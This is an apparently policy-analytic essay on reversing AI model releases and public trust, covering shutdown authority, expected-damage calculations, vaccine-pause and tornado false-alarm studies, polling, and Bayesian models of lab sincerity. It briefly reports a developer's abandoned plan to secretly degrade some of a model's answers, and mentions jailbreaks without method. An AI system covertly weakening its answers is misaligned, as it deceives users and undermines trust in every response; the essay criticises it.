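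Opus 4.8 stayed on sale during the June shutdown, which must have made the shutdown easier for many customers, but Anthropic still acted only under a government order. It thought the jailbreak too minor to justify a recall, so the episode does not show whether it would withdraw a profitable model that it did consider dangerous. A developer could at least test whether a shutdown would work by regularly moving some customers to a substitute model for an hour.

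### Who can order a stop

If a developer has reasons to delay, someone else may need the power to act.

| Who | Grounds | Time taken | How others can contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Any that its contracts allow | Hours | Customers can complain, leave or sue |
| US Commerce Department, using export controls | National security | Hours, for Fable 5 | No public hearing took place |
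| FDA, for drugs with accelerated approval | A failed or neglected confirmatory trial, among others | Four years after Makena's trial result; seven months from proposal to withdrawal for Pepaxto | The company can appeal, and Makena's hearing was public |

Export controls are a poor tool for recalling a dangerous product, because they depend on who uses it. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality in June, it could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's concerns.

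The FDA judges the drug itself and has to give reasons that the company can challenge. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but patients kept taking Makena during the dispute. Drug companies sometimes act faster on their own. Biogen Idec withdrew natalizumab about three months after its approval, but the brain infections were a clearer signal than an AI developer is likely to get from cyberattacks.

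### How much evidence each step needs

The harder a step is to reverse, the more evidence of safety a developer should have before taking it. A simple calculation illustrates roughly how much more. Suppose that a wider release of a safe model is worth $10 million a month to the public for two years, or $240 million in all, and that a wider release of an unsafe model does $200 million of damage a month. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores any benefits from an unsafe model.

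If the model is hosted and the developer shuts it down after two months, the damage is $400 million. Add $200 million for copied abilities and exploits that remain in use, and the total is $600 million. If nobody can or will stop the model, the damage over two years is $4.8 billion. The release breaks even when p, the chance that the model is unsafe, satisfies

p × damage = (1 − p) × $240 million.

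| Release | Expected damage if the model is unsafe | Highest acceptable chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, and the developer will certainly stop it | $600 million | 29% |
| Hosted, with an even chance that the developer stops it | $2.7 billion | 8% |
| Open weights | $4.8 billion | 5% |

The middle row, hosted models that a developer may be unwilling to switch off, matters most for current releases. Releasing such a model requires nearly as much evidence as releasing open weights. A developer that wants credit for being able to reverse a release should therefore publish the conditions under which it would do so, and give someone outside the company the power to enforce them.

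A developer with a new model that is very good at hacking might first give it to 50 software companies. The developer needs little evidence of safety at this stage, but it should know everyone who has access, including contractors, and test whether it can cut off any of them within an hour. The companies' work will show how useful the model is to defenders and how many flaws still need fixing.

Before offering the hosted model to everyone, the developer needs evidence that its safeguards can withstand expert attack. It should also have a substitute ready, contracts that allow a shutdown, and a way to detect distillation. If the safeguards fail, it can limit access to the 50 partners again, but it can't retrieve what others have already copied.

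Suppose a year then passes without serious misuse, and the developer considers publishing the weights. That record is mostly evidence about the model with safeguards, monitoring and bans in place, and anyone who downloads the weights can avoid all three. The developer would need new evidence about the model without these protections, including versions that outside experts have retrained for hacking. The developer could publish the weights if the unprotected model adds little to what attackers can already download, or if defenders have fixed enough of the flaws it can find. Otherwise, the developer should keep the model hosted.

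## How restricting and then releasing affects public trust

People trust a company when they expect it to behave well. The company deserves that trust if it has the evidence and the incentives to behave as they expect. Good publicity can make people trust a careless company, and a careful one can lose their trust by explaining itself badly. Polls measure how much people trust a company but not whether it deserves that trust.

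People can also stop trusting a product while still trusting the body that vouches for it. This is easy with medicines, because one organisation makes the drug and another judges it. In spring 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview, judged it too dangerous to sell and then judged a model of the same class safe enough. Anyone who doubted Anthropic's judgment had no separate authority to rely on.

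### Two vaccines paused in 2021

The closest parallels researchers have measured are COVID-19 vaccines that authorities paused and then restarted. On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after reports of rare blood clots, mostly in women under 50. They lifted the pause ten days later.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, pooled two web surveys that reached 56,193 unvaccinated American adults before, during and after the pause. The share who planned to delay or refuse vaccination rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. The pause did not noticeably speed up the rise in hesitancy, but hesitancy did not fall after the vaccine returned.

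These trends are hard to interpret because, as willing people got their shots, the hesitant share of the unvaccinated would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. Also, only 5% to 7% of the people who saw the invitations took part.

The second survey asked people directly about the pause. Among the unvaccinated, 48% said it made them less willing to have the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43% said it made them less willing to have the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines, which nobody had paused. Doubts about one product had spread to its competitors. Opinions of the safety monitoring system depended heavily on whether people already trusted the CDC:

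| Effect of the pause on trust in the safety system | People who trusted the CDC | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| More trust | 47% | 19% |
| Less trust | 13% | 52% |

The vaccine pause seems to have reassured people who trusted the authorities and alarmed people who didn't. Part of this difference may not be real, since people who already disliked vaccines could easily blame the pause for an opinion they held before it.

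The restart was also less careful than it should have been. In a follow-up survey of 1,845 people who said they got the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after the pause, 17.5% reported receiving no information about the clots. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* (Mishra and Dexter, 2024) reports gaps in the public's understanding of the CDC's messages.

By 15 March 2021, 18 European countries had suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine because of blood clots. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency announced that the benefits outweighed the risks, and 15 governments brought the vaccine back within hours. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) uses a survey that happened to be running in Luxembourg and nearby regions to compare people who answered shortly before the announcement with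 people who answered shortly after. It estimates that the share willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine rose from about 33% to 82%.

That large a jump is only limited evidence that a respected regulator can restore confidence almost at once. The estimate rests mainly on 128 people who answered within several days of the announcement, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21 to 83 percentage points. It also doesn't separate the effect of the agency's words from that of the governments' decisions to resume.

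Dutch researchers found much less change. *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) compares a survey run shortly before the Dutch suspension with another run shortly after vaccinations resumed, with 2,628 responses. General willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine did not change significantly. Trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 on a five-point scale. Willingness to have AstraZeneca's vaccine was 0.7 points lower than willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine in general, though some of that gap may have existed before the suspension.

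The Dutch and Luxembourg results are compatible if confidence collapsed during the suspension and then recovered, because the Dutch surveys would have missed the low point. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites Italian research in which the suspension led people to switch to Pfizer's vaccine, which fits the larger doubts about AstraZeneca's own.

In all these cases a public authority paused the product after reports of injuries and then restarted it. These cases resemble the Commerce Department's suspension of Claude Fable 5 more than Anthropic's own restriction of Mythos Preview. No comparable survey seems to have measured trust in the FDA before and after a contested drug approval such as Aduhelm's.

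### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

If people decide that the April warning about Mythos Preview was exaggerated, they may ignore the next one. Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most thoroughly for tornadoes, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but their results conflict.

The most worrying study, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), compared tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Casualties are the outcome that matters most, but the study did not observe whether people had ignored warnings.

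In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a real warning, what they had done in response. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower when the false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher. Yet people in those counties did not think they had more false alarms. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had a rate above 50%. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result because it is hard to see how false alarms change behaviour if people barely notice them.

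A later and larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual rate of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, even though about 30% of respondents lived in counties where no tornado warning in five years had been followed by an observed tornado. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. Lim and colleagues concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown". They also describe an experiment with winter weather warnings in which fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance.

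Missed disasters also damage trust. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked both false alarms and missed events to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. For volcanoes, missed eruptions may do more damage than false alarms. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, observers later considered the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière justified although no eruption followed, whereas the lack of warning before the eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism. A developer that worries about looking foolish for restricting a model that turns out to be safe should also consider how it would look if it released one that did serious damage.

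Tornado research mostly concerns repeated false alarms, whereas AI developers have issued few public warnings of this kind. People also find out within hours whether a tornado arrived, but nobody can observe what criminals would have done with Mythos Preview in April. Releasing a similar model with new safeguards doesn't prove the warning false, although people may well remember it that way. They may also forgive a mistake they consider reasonable. Among people in Trainor's survey who understood what a false alarm was, more than three quarters volunteered an opinion on whether it was justified.

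### What polls show about AI

No study isolates the effect of withholding an AI model and then releasing it. The closest is a panel survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The centre interviewed 1,241 American adults in February and March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and again between 16 June and 19 July, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.

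| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change in points, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Government regulation of AI has fallen short | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

(The percentages come from each survey's full sample, of about 1,300 people.)

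The survey found no clear change in what people expected from AI or in how much regulation they wanted. It was able to detect a real change of opinion, since it recorded a large rise in opposition to data centres. But it had no question about trust in AI companies, so it could have missed a change in how people saw Anthropic.

The centre happened to interview about half of the second sample while Fable 5 was suspended and the other half after it returned. The published results combine the two halves, but comparing them would be an easy first test of whether the return affected opinion. With about 650 people in each half, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

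AI companies had little public trust to lose. In a YouGov survey of almost 52,000 Americans in late 2025, which Anthropic commissioned and published as its Public Record, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. A week before the Mythos announcement, a Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also described trust in AI as low. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), based on recorded answers from 1,087 adults in March and early April, found that most knew too little to tell AI companies apart, so many people might struggle to connect a reversal with the company responsible. One company's reversal might then go largely unnoticed, or it might reduce trust in all of them, as doubts about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine reduced trust in other vaccines.

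Anthropic had a good reputation among people who did know it. In May, while Mythos Preview was still restricted, the *Axios Harris Poll 100* (2026) ranked it 15th among the 100 most visible brands. Anthropic had not appeared in the poll before (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score to show whether the restriction helped.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters who should decide whether a model is safe. The survey ran on 10 and 11 June, just after the launch of Fable 5 and just before its suspension. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute is an advocacy group, and support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question.

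Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports a poll from the following week, after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. In that poll, 89% of respondents supported independent review before release, and 80% thought the federal government should be able to block a risky system. In another Quinnipiac University poll in September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

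These results suggest that a developer's assurance about its own model will convince few people, however the developer handles the release. They don't show how the public judged Anthropic's reversal, because none of the questions mentioned it and the Annenberg panel shows that most Americans already wanted more regulation before April.

To measure the effect on trust, researchers could randomly assign people to read that a company released a model immediately, that it restricted the model and released it nine weeks later, or that it did the same but an outside team tested the safeguards before the release. They could then ask separately about trust in the model, the company and the testers.

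### Reactions to the 2026 releases

Commentators criticized Anthropic for opposite reasons. Bruce Schneier thought the company had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do, while the presidential adviser David Sacks accused it of refusing to fix or withdraw Fable 5, which he considered dangerous. These complaints are hard to reconcile, since releasing a model with unremarkable abilities would carry little risk. A developer that issues a warning and then releases a similar model should expect both. Others defended Anthropic, including Simon Willison in April and dozens of security experts in June. All these critics and defenders are specialists or officials, so their views are poor evidence of wider public opinion.

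The fastest backlash was against Anthropic's plan to secretly weaken some of Fable 5's answers, and had little to do with the reversal. Goldman (2026) reported the day after the launch that the company had already abandoned the plan, and Fortune (2026) attributed the change to criticism. Secret weakening is especially bad for trust because it gives customers a reason to doubt every answer, including unaltered ones.

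### When a warning is costly

A warning is more believable if a company that didn't mean it would lose money by giving it. Economists call this a costly signal. A lab that withholds a model loses sales, which it might not accept just for publicity. But if the publicity is worth more than the lost sales, a cynical lab would withhold the model too, so outsiders couldn't tell from the decision whether the lab believed its own warning.

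Let C be what a lab loses by withholding a model, B what it gains in publicity and new business, and H the value a sincere lab places on preventing the harm. A lab that is only marketing withholds the model if B is greater than C, while a sincere lab withholds it if B + H is greater than C. Withholding therefore distinguishes the two only when C is between B and B + H.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding a model costs a lab $300 million (C) and that a sincere lab values the harm it avoids by withholding at $500 million (H). If the publicity from withholding is worth $100 million, a marketing lab would lose $200 million by withholding and won't do it, but a sincere lab will. If the publicity is worth $400 million, both labs will withhold.

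Outsiders can't tell which situation Anthropic was in. It didn't sell its best model to the public for nine weeks. Axios reported that Fable 5 launched at double the price of Anthropic's Opus models, which suggests customers would have paid a lot for a similar model in April. Anthropic also gave its partners free usage credits and donated money to open-source security groups. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which could win customers who wanted the strongest model available.

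Anthropic's sacrifice was smaller than it looks. The company kept selling its Opus models and only postponed sales of a Mythos-class model. Credits for its own product cost it less than their face value, and they let some of the world's largest businesses try a model they might later pay for. If Anthropic was short of computing capacity, as some officials believed and the company denied, it could not have served many more customers anyway.

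The publicity may also have been very valuable. Fortune put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, shortly after the company filed to go public. If the attention raised that value by 1%, the gain would be nearly $10 billion. Nobody has shown that it did, but a possible gain of that size makes the lost sales much weaker evidence of sincerity.

Some other actions would be harder for an insincere lab to imitate. A lab could keep a model restricted after a rival had started selling an equally capable one, when it would lose customers each week and gain little new publicity. It could also give outside assessors the power to delay a launch. Publishing unfavourable results also hurts the lab, so OpenAI's disclosure that the British testers had jailbroken GPT-5.6 is better evidence of its honesty than a favourable result would have been.

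### How far a quick release should lower trust

A simple calculation shows how an observer might weigh a reversal. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a lab meant its warning and a 40% chance that the warning was marketing. The lab then releases the model, or one like it, within three months. A sincere lab might do this with probability 0.4, because good safeguards often take longer to build. A marketing lab might do it with probability 0.8, because it always intended to sell. The observer's belief that the lab was sincere should fall to

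(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.24 / 0.56 ≈ 43%.

Next, outside experts put the safeguards through a demanding test. A lab that believed its own warning would have worked hard on them, so suppose it passes with probability 0.7, and a marketing lab with probability 0.2. If the lab passes, belief in its sincerity rises to

(0.43 × 0.7) / (0.43 × 0.7 + 0.57 × 0.2) ≈ 72%.

The observer ends up more confident than before the release. The same method gives these results for observers who start with different opinions:

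| Belief in sincerity at the start | After the quick release | If the lab then passes the test | If it fails instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 30% | 4% |
| 60% | 43% | 72% | 22% |
| 90% | 82% | 94% | 63% |

All the probabilities are assumptions, and nobody has measured how often sincere or insincere labs release early. Modest changes to these probabilities can noticeably change the results. If a sincere lab would release within three months with probability 0.6, for example because a rival had nearly caught up, the quick release lowers belief that the lab is sincere only from 60% to 53%. Passing an easy test also changes belief little. If 90% of sincere labs and 80% of insincere labs would pass, a pass raises belief only from 43% to 46%.

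The calculation also assumes that the speed of the release and the test result are independent once the lab's motive is known. In practice they are probably connected. A sincere lab may release quickly because its safeguards are already good enough to pass. If sincere labs with safeguards that good release within three months with probability 0.6, and the other numbers stay the same, the final figure rises from 72% to 80%. But a lab in a hurry may pick lenient testers, in which case a pass would be weaker evidence.

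Every observer in the table moves in the same direction, but people in the Johnson & Johnson survey moved in opposite directions after the same pause. They may have disagreed about what the pause meant. Someone who distrusts a lab may assume that it would pass any test because it chose the testers. That person thinks a pass is equally likely whether or not the lab is sincere, so a pass doesn't change their view of its sincerity. To persuade sceptics, a lab needs testers the sceptics would have chosen themselves.

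It also helps if, before anyone knows the result, the lab promises to publish it. With the probabilities above, a sincere lab that makes this promise has a 30% risk of failing in public, compared with 80% for a marketing lab. Because the promise is riskier for a marketing lab, it gives an observer some reason to trust a lab that makes it more, even before the test begins.
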